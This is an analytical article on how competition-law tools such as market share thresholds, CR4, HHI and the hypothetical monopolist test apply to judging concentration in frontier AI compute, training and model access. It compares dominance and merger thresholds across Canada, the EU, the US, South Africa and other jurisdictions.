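# Using market share thresholds and concentration ratios to judge who holds frontier AI capability

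## What shares and concentration ratios measure, and what frontier AI capability is

Market shares and concentration ratios describe how a market's business is divided among its firms. Competition authorities, the public bodies that enforce antimonopoly laws and review mergers, use them as a first sign that one firm, or a few together, may face too little competition. A market share threshold is the share, such as 35% or 60%, at which an authority looks further or presumes that a firm is dominant. Economists now apply the same measures to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the computing hardware behind them. But they devised the measures for markets with sellers, buyers and prices, and some of what matters about frontier AI is never offered for sale.

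### Market power, dominance and the law

Market power is the ability to set price, quality, access or other terms without rivals or customers preventing it. The only baker on an island can double the price of bread and keep most customers, because they have no other bakery to go to. The power also has to last. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), a firm has market power if it can profitably keep prices above the competitive level for a period of time, or keep output, quality, variety or innovation below it.

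Dominance is the legal finding that a firm or group of firms has substantial market power in a defined market. The European Commission describes a dominant firm as one that can behave, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, its customers and consumers. Although market power comes in degrees, a firm is either dominant or not at a given date. Several firms can also be dominant together even if none is dominant alone, which is called joint dominance, or collective dominance in EU texts.

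To find that a firm is dominant, a competition authority normally needs to define a relevant market, the set of products and places that customers treat as close substitutes. The firm's market share is its part of that market's total. How the market is defined can therefore decide the result, since a firm that sells 30 units has 30% of a market of 100 units but 60% of a market of 50.

Authorities usually measure market share by sales, in money or in units. Canada's Competition Bureau also accepts capacity to produce and, in some natural-resource industries, reserves (*Abuse of Dominance Enforcement Guidelines*, 2019). The European Commission may count users where a product is free, and research spending or patents where firms invest heavily in research.

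Being dominant is generally lawful. Article 102, the EU treaty provision on dominant firms, allows a firm to win a dominant position through its own skills and abilities but forbids it to abuse that position, for instance by pricing below cost to drive out a rival. US courts likewise treat monopoly power as illegal only when anticompetitive conduct accompanies it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly*. The usual reason is that the hope of a monopolist's profits helps motivate firms to invest in new products, so penalizing them for winning would discourage them from trying to win.

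Under Canada's 2019 guidelines, an abuse requires dominance, a practice of anti-competitive acts, and a substantial lessening or prevention of competition. Parliament has since restructured that test, and the Competition Bureau (2025) has consulted on new guidelines. According to the law firm Fasken's *Competition Bureau releases proposed enforcement* (2025), the amended Act now explicitly provides that a firm commits no abuse by becoming or staying dominant simply through superior competitive performance.

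### CR4 and HHI

A single firm's share leaves out the rest of the market. Two summary figures bring it in. The four-firm concentration ratio, or CR4, is the sum of the market shares of the four largest firms:

$$\text{CR4} = s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all $n$ firms:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

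The HHI runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly, since 100² is 10,000. Some economists write shares as fractions of one, which gives a scale from 0 to 1. US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800, according to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*.

Take two markets with four firms each. In one, every firm has 25%. In the other, the leader has 70% and the rest have 10% apiece. CR4 is 100% in both, so anyone who looks only at CR4 will think them alike. The HHIs are far apart:

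$$25^2 + 25^2 + 25^2 + 25^2 = 2{,}500$$

$$70^2 + 10^2 + 10^2 + 10^2 = 5{,}200$$

Squaring makes the difference, because it gives large shares more than proportional weight. The leader alone contributes 4,900 of the 5,200 points. Another way to see it is to split the index in two:

$$\text{HHI} = \frac{10{,}000}{n} + n\sigma^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the shares, a measure of how unequal they are. Both markets have four firms, so the first term is 2,500 in each. The second term is zero when the shares are equal and 2,700 when they are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The HHI therefore rises when the number of firms falls or their shares become more unequal, while CR4 is always 100% in a four-firm market.

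If all firms are the same size, the HHI is 10,000 divided by the number of firms. Dividing 10,000 by any market's HHI therefore gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an economic study of the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) credits this reading to the economist Morris Adelman, who proposed it in 1969. The even market is equivalent to four equal-sized firms and the lopsided one to about 1.9, although it also has four firms.

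That number is a kind of average and can hide a leader. Consider a third market, in which one firm has 50% and fifty others have 1% each:

| Shares (%) | CR4 | HHI | Equivalent equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100% | 2,500 | 4.0 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 100% | 5,200 | 1.9 |
| 50, and fifty firms at 1 | 53% | 2,550 | 3.9 |

The first and third markets have nearly the same HHI. The third looks by far the most open by CR4, yet one firm makes half of all sales there and no rival has more than 1%. An analyst therefore needs the largest firm's share as well as HHI and CR4.

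Market shares and concentration ratios do not measure market power. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the hearing on Market Concentration* (2019) gives the reasons. A market may be concentrated because a few firms competed hard, cut prices and outgrew less efficient rivals. In a market with many sellers, each may still have power over its own customers if products differ a great deal or buyers are reluctant to switch.

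The index also depends on what the shares measure. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found an HHI of 0.054 for AI computing and hardware, which is 540 on the usual scale and equivalent to about 18 equal-sized participants. It based shares on the number of business relationships between companies, counting each equally whatever its value, and warns that revenue-based shares would probably show higher concentration. Akimitsu reports that a single firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips for AI work. That firm's share alone would add about 7,400 points to the index. The product categories are not identical, but a good deal of the gap comes from the choice of what to count.

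### Compute, training and access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given date, so a model can leave the frontier without changing. Frontier AI capability is the ability to train, run or use models at that level, whether or not the holder sells anything. A developer uses computing capacity from chips to train a model, and running the trained model for whoever has access to it takes further capacity.

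Compute, the first layer, is the computing capacity of AI chips. Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure their combined capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The research group Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

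Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google, and the chips they are betting* (2026), and competes with AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Five hyperscalers, or very large data-centre companies, together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Most of them rent out part of their compute, as do specialists such as CoreWeave.

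Training uses compute and data to produce a file of weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI were the developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026. Leading Chinese laboratories also compete on capability with fewer resources, but Epoch AI's estimates do not yet cover them.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, gave economic reasons to expect few developers at the frontier. They argued that training a model has a large one-time cost while each further use costs little, so the average cost falls as a developer serves more users. They therefore expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards a natural monopoly, which one producer can serve more cheaply than several, but expected intense competition among models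 behind the frontier.

Model access is the use of a trained model through an app, a programming interface, a cloud service or downloaded weights. Developers sell it directly, and so do the big cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, these companies host models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Access comes closest to an ordinary market. For early 2026, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices for running language models, puts OpenAI's share at 34%, the market's CR4 at 81% and its HHI at 2,086, equivalent to 4.8 equal-sized firms.

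A company can appear in more than one layer. Google designs chips, rents out compute, trains frontier models and sells access to them. SpaceX trains its own models and rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### Where sales and capability come apart

Competition authorities' tools mostly measure shares of sales in a market. Frontier AI capability is the ability to build, run or withhold the most capable systems, and a company's share of sales can overstate or understate it.

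Suppose developers A and B each make half of all sales of model access, so the HHI is 5,000. Developer C has trained a stronger model than either and uses it only for its own research. C's market share is zero because its output is captive supply, which a firm uses itself and does not sell. Now suppose a cloud company, D, starts reselling A's model and takes over sales equal to 20 percentage points of A's market share. If a statistician credits those sales to D, the shares of A, B and D become 30, 50 and 20, and the HHI falls to 3,800. The market looks less concentrated, but D cannot train a model, A's model still serves the same customers, and C's share is still zero.

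Compute raises a similar difficulty, because a company's share depends on whether chips are counted by owner or by user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so they barely appear in a count by owner. Counted by use, Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 put OpenAI first with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind second with 1.58 million, and Anthropic third with 1.19 million. Google DeepMind's figure covers only the part of its parent company's chips that it uses. Shares of use are the better guide to who can train a large model now, though shares of ownership are more informative about who could cut off a developer's access to chips by refusing to renew its lease.

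The power to refuse to sell an input is different from the power to raise its price. Akimitsu shows that a rise in an input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If an input makes up 1% of the cost, doubling its price adds about 1%. But if the product cannot be made without the input and the only supplier stops selling it, production stops. Competition law makes some allowance for this. The Competition Bureau accepts that a firm may control a market in which it does not compete, through an input that the competitors there need, and that market shares may then be irrelevant.

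Market share based on sales can understate how widely an open-weight model is used. Its developer may record few sales while thousands of organisations run the model on their own or rented chips, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

### The order of an assessment

An EU abuse case has up to three stages. The European Commission asks whether the firm is dominant, then whether its conduct distorts competition, and then, where necessary, whether the conduct has an objective justification. Shares belong mainly to the first stage. For frontier AI, that stage breaks down into these steps:

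1. Choose a share indicator and establish what passing it triggers, since a mark that only prompts a closer look can tolerate rougher data than one that shifts the burden of proof.
2. Draw the relevant market around models, compute or training.
3. Measure shares of model access.
4. Measure shares of compute, separating the firms that own it from those that use it.
5. Judge concentration in training, where developers mostly produce for themselves and there is no sales total to divide.
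6. Trace which firms own, fund or supply one another, and recount those that are not independent.
7. Check the result against evidence outside the shares, such as barriers to entry and the ability to exclude rivals.
8. Decide what the thresholds support saying about control of frontier AI capability.

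## Choosing a threshold and knowing what it triggers

The 35% and 60% marks come from guidelines that Canada's Competition Bureau issued in July 2001 and has since replaced. The Bureau used them as screens, so a firm above the mark could expect further questions but no other consequence from the number alone. The 35% figure has more legal effect in some other countries. In South Africa, for example, a firm with 35% of a market is legally dominant unless it can show that it lacks market power. Calling an AI developer "over the threshold" therefore means little unless readers know whose threshold it is and what happens to a firm that passes it.

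### The Canadian marks from 2001 to 2026

Under the Competition Bureau's *Enforcement Guidelines on the Abuse of Dominance Provisions* (2001), a single firm's share below 35% generally raised no concern about market power, while a share of 35% or more generally prompted further examination. For a group of firms suspected of joint dominance, the threshold was a combined share of 60%. Reaching either threshold only kept an investigation open. To win an order, the Bureau still had to prove abuse before the Competition Tribunal, the specialised body that decides these cases.

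The Bureau had set both thresholds far below the shares in the four cases it had fought by 2001. NutraSweet supplied 95% of the aspartame sold in Canada, Laidlaw had between 87% and 100% of various markets for commercial waste collection, Nielsen had the whole market for tracking sales with scanner data, and Tele-Direct had at least 80% of local markets for telephone directory advertising. In Laidlaw, the Tribunal remarked that a share under 50% would not establish dominance even provisionally, though the Bureau read this as leaving room for other proof. No contested case had tested the 60% threshold for joint dominance, because both joint-dominance matters to date had ended in consent orders in which everyone assumed joint dominance.

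The Bureau also considered how the rest of the market was divided, comparing a firm with 55% that faces one rival with 45% to the same firm facing many small rivals, none above 10%. In its view, a firm is more likely to be able to keep prices high when it is much larger than its competitors, so the market with many small rivals is more worrying. The HHI is higher for the market with one large rival, at 5,050, than for one with, for instance, four rivals at 10% and one at 5%, at 3,450. That order is probably right if the concern is that two big firms will stop competing, but probably wrong if the concern is that one firm can act without being constrained by its rivals.

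McCarthy Tétrault's *Competition Bureau Issues Draft Enforcement Guidelines on the Abuse of Dominance Provisions* reports that a March 2012 draft raised the group mark to 65%. The economist Michael Noel (2013) found in *The 2012 Abuse of Dominance Guidelines* that the final version, issued that September, was essentially unchanged. It kept 35% as a safe harbour, a share below which the Bureau would generally leave a firm alone. McMillan's *New abuse of dominance enforcement guidelines* explains that the Bureau would generally examine a firm with a share between 35% and 50% only if the conduct under complaint was likely to increase the firm's market power within a reasonable time.

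In 2019 the Competition Bureau removed the safe harbour. A share of at least 50% for one firm, or 65% combined for a group, now generally prompts examination. Below 50%, the Bureau generally looks further only if other evidence points to substantial market power or the firm seems likely to gain it through its conduct. The change left a firm with 40% roughly where it had been since 2012, but a firm with 20% lost its near-automatic clearance.

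The latest version is a draft of October 31, 2025. The law firm Blakes reports that the Competition Bureau would keep 50% and 65% for abuse of dominance but use 30% for the draft's other provisions, such as those on refusal to deal and agreements between firms. Abuse of dominance requires a substantial degree of market power, which may explain its higher thresholds. Fasken notes a general move away from explicit safe harbours. Fasken's *Competition Bureau Proposes New Cartel Enforcement Guidelines* (2026) still called the draft "proposed" in September 2026, so the Bureau does not appear to have finished it. Until it publishes a final version, the Bureau presents the draft as information on how it enforces the law.

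These changes matter for a firm in the middle of the range. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* put OpenAI's share of model access at 34% in early 2026. If the study defined the market correctly, the Bureau would generally have looked no further in 2001, because that share is one percentage point below the threshold it used then. Since 2019 the Bureau has been free to look further if it has other evidence. Under the draft, in a refusal-to-deal case, it would consider the firm more likely to have market power because its share exceeds 30%.

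### Merger screens

Competition authorities use a separate set of thresholds for mergers, to judge whether joining two firms would add to market power. Some figures appear in both sets, so the two are easy to confuse.

The Competition Bureau's *Merger Enforcement Guidelines*, in force since 2011, contain two kinds of safe harbour. If the merged firm would have less than 35% of the market, the Bureau generally will not challenge the merger on the ground that the firm could raise prices by itself. If CR4 would be below 65%, or the merged firm would have less than 10% of the market, the Bureau generally will not challenge the merger on the ground that the remaining firms could more easily raise prices together. Two firms with 4% each could therefore merge in a market where CR4 is 90%.

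Canada's official use of CR4 is modest. A CR4 of 65% or more removes one reason for leaving a merger alone, but it does not mean that any firm is dominant.

Parliament has since gone further and written a presumption into the Competition Act. As the Competition Bureau's *Proposed Merger Enforcement Guidelines* (2025) set out, a merger now counts as substantially harmful to competition, unless other evidence proves otherwise, when:

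- the HHI rises by more than 100, and
- either the HHI ends above 1,800 or the merging firms' combined share is above 30%.

The rise is easy to work out. If firms with shares $a$ and $b$ merge, two squares disappear from the index and a larger one replaces them:

$$\Delta\text{HHI} = (a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2ab$$

A firm with a 30% share that buys one with 2% raises the index by 120 points. A merger between two firms with 7% each raises it by 98, just below the threshold.

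Even specialists misstate this rule. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2026) applies the required HHI rise of 100 only to the 1,800 test, not to the 30% share test. On that wording, a firm with a 30% share that bought one with 1% would face the presumption, because their combined share is 31%. Under the Act it would not, because the HHI rises by only 60. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Competition Bureau Draft Guidelines* joins the 30% and 1,800 tests with "and", which means a merger would have to meet both. Suppose firms with 25% and 6% merge in a market where 69 others have 1% each. On the Institute's wording, the presumption would not apply, because the HHI ends at 1,030. Under the Act it does apply, because the combined share is 31% and the HHI has risen by 300.

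The 2011 guidelines stay in place until the Bureau finishes the new ones, but the Act overrides them. A merged firm with a 32% market share is therefore inside the old safe harbour but may still face the statutory presumption. According to the Canadian Bar Association's *Consultation on Draft Updated Merger Enforcement Guidelines*, the Bureau proposes to drop the safe harbour, which has been in its merger guidelines since 1992.

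Canada's new figures follow the 2023 US merger guidelines, as ICLE points out. Under those guidelines, the US agencies also presume harm when a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. Under the previous US guidelines, from 2010, a market was highly concentrated only above 2,500, and the presumption required a rise of more than 200. The estimated HHI for model access in early 2026 is 2,086, so the same market is "moderately concentrated" by the 2010 standard and "highly concentrated" by the 2023 standard.

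At a share of 34%, OpenAI could hardly buy a competitor without meeting the presumption. A rival with 1.5% would do it:

$$2 \times 34 \times 1.5 = 102$$

But the presumption attaches to the purchase. It gives an authority no case against a developer that reached 34% by winning customers.

### A group's share and CR4

The 60% and 65% thresholds for joint dominance apply to the combined share of the firms that, on the authority's theory, hold market power together, whatever their number or rank. CR4 also adds up the shares of several firms, but it always uses the four largest.

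CR4 and the joint share of the firms at issue can fall on opposite sides of Canada's 65% threshold. In a market with shares of 28%, 22%, 16%, 12%, 12% and 10%, CR4 is 78%, but if the complaint concerns the firms with 22% and 16%, their joint share is only 38%. In a market where five firms have 14% each and thirty others have 1% each, CR4 is 56%, but if the five leaders act as a group, their joint share is 70%.

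The four largest sellers of model access had a combined share of 81% in early 2026, which is a CR4. The hyperscalers' 71% of AI compute is instead the combined share of five firms that Epoch AI grouped because they are in the same business. Both numbers exceed 65%, but they are evidence of joint dominance only if there is a reason to treat the firms as one. Without OpenAI, the other three sellers of model access have a combined 47%.

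Noel thinks authorities could abuse this test. If parallel behaviour is enough to put firms in a group, an authority can keep adding firms that behave alike until their combined share reaches the threshold. Firms with no real market power could then face a case. He argues that parallel behaviour is common because, in a market with a few large firms, each would be foolish to ignore the others' prices. US courts have rejected the idea of joint dominance, and Noel thinks enforcing it risks more harm than good except where firms openly collude.

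That last conclusion is stronger than his argument requires. An authority can avoid the problem by deciding who belongs to the group before it adds up any shares, and the Bureau does look at how vigorously the members compete. But his warning fully applies to reports that add up the shares of "the leading AI labs" and compare the total with 60%. Almost any such list will reach 60%, because its members were chosen for being well known.

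### The same numbers in other countries

Section 7 of South Africa's Competition Act sets three tiers for deciding whether a firm is dominant. A firm with at least 45% of a market is dominant by definition. With at least 35% but less than 45%, it is dominant unless it can show that it does not have market power. Below 35%, it is dominant only if whoever brings the case establishes that it has market power. Ukrainian law is close to the middle tier, since a firm with more than 35% is dominant unless it proves that it faces significant competition. Ukraine's 2026 methodology for assessing dominance uses the same figure.

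A 60% threshold can also apply to either a group of firms or a single firm. In 2001, Canada applied it to a group's combined share. The competition authorities in Singapore and Malaysia apply it to one firm, treating a share above 60% as a sign that the firm is probably dominant and weighing it with other evidence.

In the EU, the Court of Justice held in the AKZO case of 1991 that a 50% market share is in itself evidence of dominance, except in exceptional circumstances. US courts usually require a larger share before they find monopoly power. In the Alcoa case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough, 60% or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly too little. In 1989, a federal appeals court reported that lower courts generally required at least 70% to 80%.

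| Mark | Whose share | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30% | Merging firms together, if the HHI rises by more than 100 | Canada, US | Rebuttable presumption that the merger is harmful |
| Above 30% | One firm, outside abuse of dominance | Canada, 2025 draft | Screen |
| 35% | One firm | Canada, 2001 | Screen |
| 35% | Merged firm | Canada, 2011 merger guidelines | Screen: safe harbour below it |
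| 35% to under 45% | One firm | South Africa | Rebuttable presumption of dominance |
| Above 35% | One firm | Ukraine | Rebuttable presumption of dominance |
| 45% | One firm | South Africa | Legal definition of dominance |
| 50% | One firm | Canada, since 2019 | Screen |
| 50% | One firm | EU | Evidence of dominance, save in exceptional circumstances |
| 60% | Group alleged to be jointly dominant | Canada, 2001 | Screen |
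| Above 60% | One firm | Singapore, Malaysia | Indicator of dominance |
| 65% | Group alleged to be jointly dominant | Canada, since 2012 | Screen |
| 65% | Four largest firms (CR4) | Canada, 2011 merger guidelines | Screen: safe harbour below it |
| 70% to 80% | One firm | US monopolization cases | Usual minimum in the courts, with no fixed rule |

The consequences of a 34% estimate vary considerably across this table. Suppose a better count raised OpenAI's share of sales to 36%. An official using the 2001 Canadian screen would examine a case they might otherwise have left alone. In South Africa or Ukraine, the burden of proof would shift to the company. In a US monopolization case, nothing would change, because both figures are far too low.

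### How high a mark should be

The height of a mark should depend on the cost of being wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that a firm with a given share really is dominant, $c$ the cost of examining it and $L$ the loss from overlooking a firm that is dominant. If an examination would find the truth, it is worth making when

$$pL > c$$

If overlooking a dominant firm is 20 times as bad as taking a look, the authority should look whenever $p$ is above 5%. A presumption of dominance needs stronger support because it can lead to a wrong finding. If wrongly finding a firm dominant is about as bad as wrongly clearing it, the presumption should apply only when $p$ is above 50%. A definition that the firm cannot rebut should require an even higher $p$.

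South Africa's tiers follow that order, with the presumption at 35% and the definition at 45%. The order does not hold across countries, because 35% was a screen in one country and is a presumption in another. Noel calls the cut-off for dominance "necessarily an arbitrary distinction", and nothing in the Canadian history suggests that the Bureau derived 35% or 60% from data on how often firms with those shares had market power.

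For frontier AI, nobody can reliably estimate $p$ at any market share, because authorities and courts have decided so few cases about these markets. This is a good reason to use a 35% or 50% threshold only to trigger an examination. An examination that finds nothing takes some time and money, but a presumption based on an unknown probability could be wrong more often than right.

### Efficiency, and the case for using shares at all

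Share thresholds are easy to apply, and a company can estimate its own share before it signs a contract or cuts a price. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, accepts in its *Comments to the Competition Bureau of Canada Regarding Anti-competitive Conduct and Agreements* (2026) that share presumptions make the law more certain and easier to administer. But it objects that the 2025 draft offers no safe harbour below 30%. In separate comments on the same draft, ICLE (2026) argues that a share under 30% should generally rule out market power, except in extraordinary circumstances. The reasoning is that a firm unsure whether the Bureau will pursue it may hold back from competing hard.

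The alternative is to measure market power directly, but this requires knowing what the price would be under competition and which costs to compare the actual price with. The Competition Bureau acknowledges practical difficulties with both. A frontier model developer that charged only what each use costs to run would never recover the cost of training, so a price well above running cost is weak evidence of market power.

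Many economists object that a high share may come from efficiency. Noel and others think the practice under complaint and its effect on competition should count for more than rough measures of share. To see the problem, suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus the total number of units they make. Each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's output (Cournot competition). If a unit costs either firm 40, each makes 20 units and the price is 60. Each has half the market, and the HHI is 5,000.

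Then firm A finds a cheaper method, and its cost falls to 10. A now makes 40 units and B makes 10. A's share is 80% and the HHI is 6,800, but the price has fallen to 50. If the two firms had instead merged while their costs were still 40, the HHI would have risen to 10,000 and the price to 70. Concentration rises in both cases, but customers pay less after A's cost falls and more after the merger.

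Harold Demsetz made this objection central to the debate in 1973. He compared profits in more and less concentrated US industries and found that large firms earned more where concentration was high, while small firms generally did not. Lower costs at the large firms explain this pattern better than concentration letting every firm charge more, which should have raised small firms' profits too.

The objection is a serious one, but it does not make shares useless. In the Cournot model, a firm's share bears an exact relation to the gap between its price and its cost:

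$$\frac{P - c_i}{P} = \frac{s_i}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $P$ is the price, $c_i$ is firm $i$'s cost per unit, $s_i$ is its market share as a fraction, and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. After A's improvement the elasticity is 1, and A keeps 40 of every 50 it charges, or 80%. So A has market power, but we can't tell from its share that it gained this power by doing something useful. Real markets also depart from the model, especially where products differ, which makes the relation looser.

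Competition law already separates dominance from conduct. Dominance alone is lawful, and the authority considers a firm's efficiency when it examines the firm's conduct. The efficiency objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat a share of 80% as proof of harm, but a weak reason not to ask how A behaves towards B. The objection also matters less for who controls frontier AI, because a developer that reached 80% through better research can withhold its model just as effectively as one that bought its rivals.

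Noel thinks the share test still has some value as a "simple safe harbor screen". Many critics of thresholds reach a similar view, and it makes sense for ordinary markets. A bakery with 5% of a city's bread sales cannot do much harm by raising its prices, because its customers will go elsewhere. A low share is usually better evidence of little market power than a high share is of a lot.

For frontier AI, a low market share is more misleading than a high one. A developer that uses all its output internally (captive supply) would fall within every safe harbour in the table, while a high share of model access at least shows that many customers rely on the firm today.

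Low shares are even harder to interpret when a firm is growing. Noel imagines an authority that sets its threshold at 65% and counts future shares as well as present ones. It would act against a firm with 45% that was on its way to 65%, but not against a firm that was steady at 60%. He considers this unfair because growing firms are often the strongest source of competition and innovation, and he is probably right if the rule is used to impose penalties. But an analyst who wants to know who will hold frontier capability in two years should look at the growing firm first.

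## Drawing the market around models, compute and training

OpenAI's 34% share of model access is hard to interpret without knowing which products make up the other 66%. These could include cheap open-weight models, free chatbots, both or neither. Changing which products count can raise OpenAI's share above a 35% threshold even if no customer changes supplier. Competition authorities usually decide what to count with a thought experiment about a price rise, which works fairly well for paid model access, less well for compute and hardly at all for training.

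### The hypothetical monopolist test

In the hypothetical monopolist test, an authority imagines that one firm has become the only seller of a group of products, and works out whether that firm would raise the price. The Competition Bureau sets out the procedure in its 2019 guidelines:

1. Start with the product under complaint. The Bureau typically adds its closest substitute straight away.
2. Suppose that a single profit-maximizing firm sells the whole group, while the terms for all other products stay the same.
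3. Ask whether that firm would raise the price by a small but significant amount, usually 5%, and keep it there for about a year.
4. If so many customers would leave that the rise loses money, add the next-best substitute and ask again about the larger group.
5. Stop at the smallest group for which the rise pays. That group is the relevant market.

The critical loss is the fraction of sales at which the gain from the higher price and the loss of customers cancel out. Let $t$ be the price rise and $m$ the margin, meaning the price minus the cost of supplying one more unit, both as fractions of the original price. If sales fall by a fraction $L$, profit stays the same when

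$$(m+t)(1-L) = m$$

and solving for $L$ gives

$$L = \frac{t}{t+m}$$

Suppose a developer sells 1,000 units of model access at $10 each, and running the model costs $4 a unit. Its margin is 60% and it earns $6,000. At $10.50 it earns $6.50 a unit, so 923 sales bring in the same $6,000. The formula gives the same answer:

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.60} \approx 7.7\%$$

If the rise would drive away less than 7.7% of sales, it is profitable, and the group is a market. If it would drive away more, the group is too small to be a market. The margin excludes the cost of training because the developer has already paid it, so frontier developers may have high margins in this sense. The critical loss falls as the margin rises, from 14.3% at a margin of 30% to 5.3% at a margin of 90%.

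A high margin makes the critical loss small, so a few departures are enough to defeat the price rise, but it is also evidence that customers are reluctant to leave. A small critical loss is therefore not enough reason on its own to draw a wide market. A developer that has chosen the most profitable price and has a 60% margin must expect to lose about 8.3% of its sales if it raises that price by 5%, or it would have charged more already. A firm that also owned the developer's rivals would lose less, because some departing customers would move to another of its products. If the sellers are alike, the rise is profitable once more than 7.7% of departing customers, about one in thirteen, do so. Two rival models can therefore form a market even if most customers who leave one don't switch to the other.

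The starting price can mislead too. A monopolist raises its price until a further rise would drive away too many customers, so at the monopoly price even poor substitutes look attractive. Many economists think this misled the US Supreme Court in 1956, when it put cellophane in the same market as other flexible wrapping. Du Pont made about 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States but less than 20% of the flexible wrapping. To avoid this error, the Bureau starts from the price that would exist without the conduct under complaint.

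### Falling prices and free products

The 5% test assumes a fairly steady price. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed model versions from 41 developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace where a buyer can switch models by changing one line of text. The price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year, or 5% in about 15 days. Most of the fall came from the arrival of better models, as developers rarely changed the list prices of versions already on sale. The index in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, a slower rate of about half each year.

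An authority would therefore have to compare the monopolist's price with a falling one. If competition would cut the price of a given capability from $10 to $2.90 over a year, a monopolist that lowers it only to $3.05 is charging 5% more than the competitive price, and one that keeps it at $10 is charging more than three times the competitive price. The ordinary comparison may suit the most expensive models better. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* found that prices halved in 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and 1.55 years for the middle class, but did not fall steadily for flagships. However, those prices are not adjusted for improvements in quality.

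A free chatbot has no price to raise by 5%, so the Competition Bureau would instead consider a small loss of quality, which might be a tighter limit on free messages. The Bureau accepts that this may not be feasible. In that case, it looks at other signs of which products users treat as interchangeable.

### How readily customers switch models

The direct evidence on price comes from OpenRouter, which measures use in tokens, the word fragments that sellers meter. *State of AI* (2026) compared prices and use across models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Better models cost more and also attract more users, which hides much of the effect of price. Zhang and colleagues controlled for capability, speed and other features. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) held the model itself constant by comparing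 companies that host the same open-weight model.

| Comparison | Sales lost per 1% price rise | Sales lost after a 5% rise |
|---|---|---|
| Across models, quality not held constant (*State of AI*) | 0.05% to 0.07% | About 0.3% |
| Across versions, allowing for capability (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Between hosts of one open-weight model (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.11% | 5.6% |

The true losses are probably larger than all three estimates in the last column. Those estimates are all below 7.7%, so with a 60% margin they would wrongly make each model version a market of its own, and even each host's copy of a model that twenty other companies also offer. A seller that would lose only 3.5% of its sales after a 5% price rise should already have raised its price, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate fails this check. Their estimate will be too low if expensive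 versions have advantages that benchmarks miss. Demirer and colleagues used day-to-day price changes, whereas the test gives customers a year to switch.

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 87% cheaper than closed models with equal benchmark scores, yet open-weight models carried a minority of OpenRouter's tokens throughout 2025. MIT Sloan reports an estimate that buyers could save about $25 billion a year, before switching costs, by moving to the best open models. Customers who pass up savings this large seem unlikely to leave over a 5% price rise. But the test depends on the customers closest to leaving. If a 5% rise would move 8% of sales to open-weight models, those models belong in the market, even if the other 92% would stay at almost any price. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, suggests who these customers might be. In its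 pricing model, low-value users move to cheap open models and high-value users stay with premium ones, so a closed developer does best to cut prices for those in between.

Buyers became more willing in 2026 to use models from outside the four leading US laboratories. Closed models accounted for about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). By July 2026, closed models from the four laboratories accounted for only 23%. The two figures cover different sets of developers. Use of the four laboratories' models also kept growing in absolute terms, so new work may explain more of the change than departing customers do.

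Older and newer models compete, but customers mostly move from old to new. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier version's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer versions from rivals take about four-fifths of what it loses, or about half under one alternative assumption. Demirer and colleagues found a different pattern in the days around individual launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. The findings may differ because rivals take longer to win customers over. Neither finding shows that customers who left an old model for a better one would go back to save 5%.

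How much older models compete with frontier ones also depends on the task. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a frontier version's share of use halves in nine weeks for programming and 29 weeks for role-play, and does not decline for translation. Older and cheaper models are therefore likely to restrain prices more for translation than for difficult coding. Demirer and colleagues found an HHI of 3,000 to 5,000 within many uses and nearly 8,000 in translation, well above the figure for all uses together. They do not claim that each use is a relevant market.

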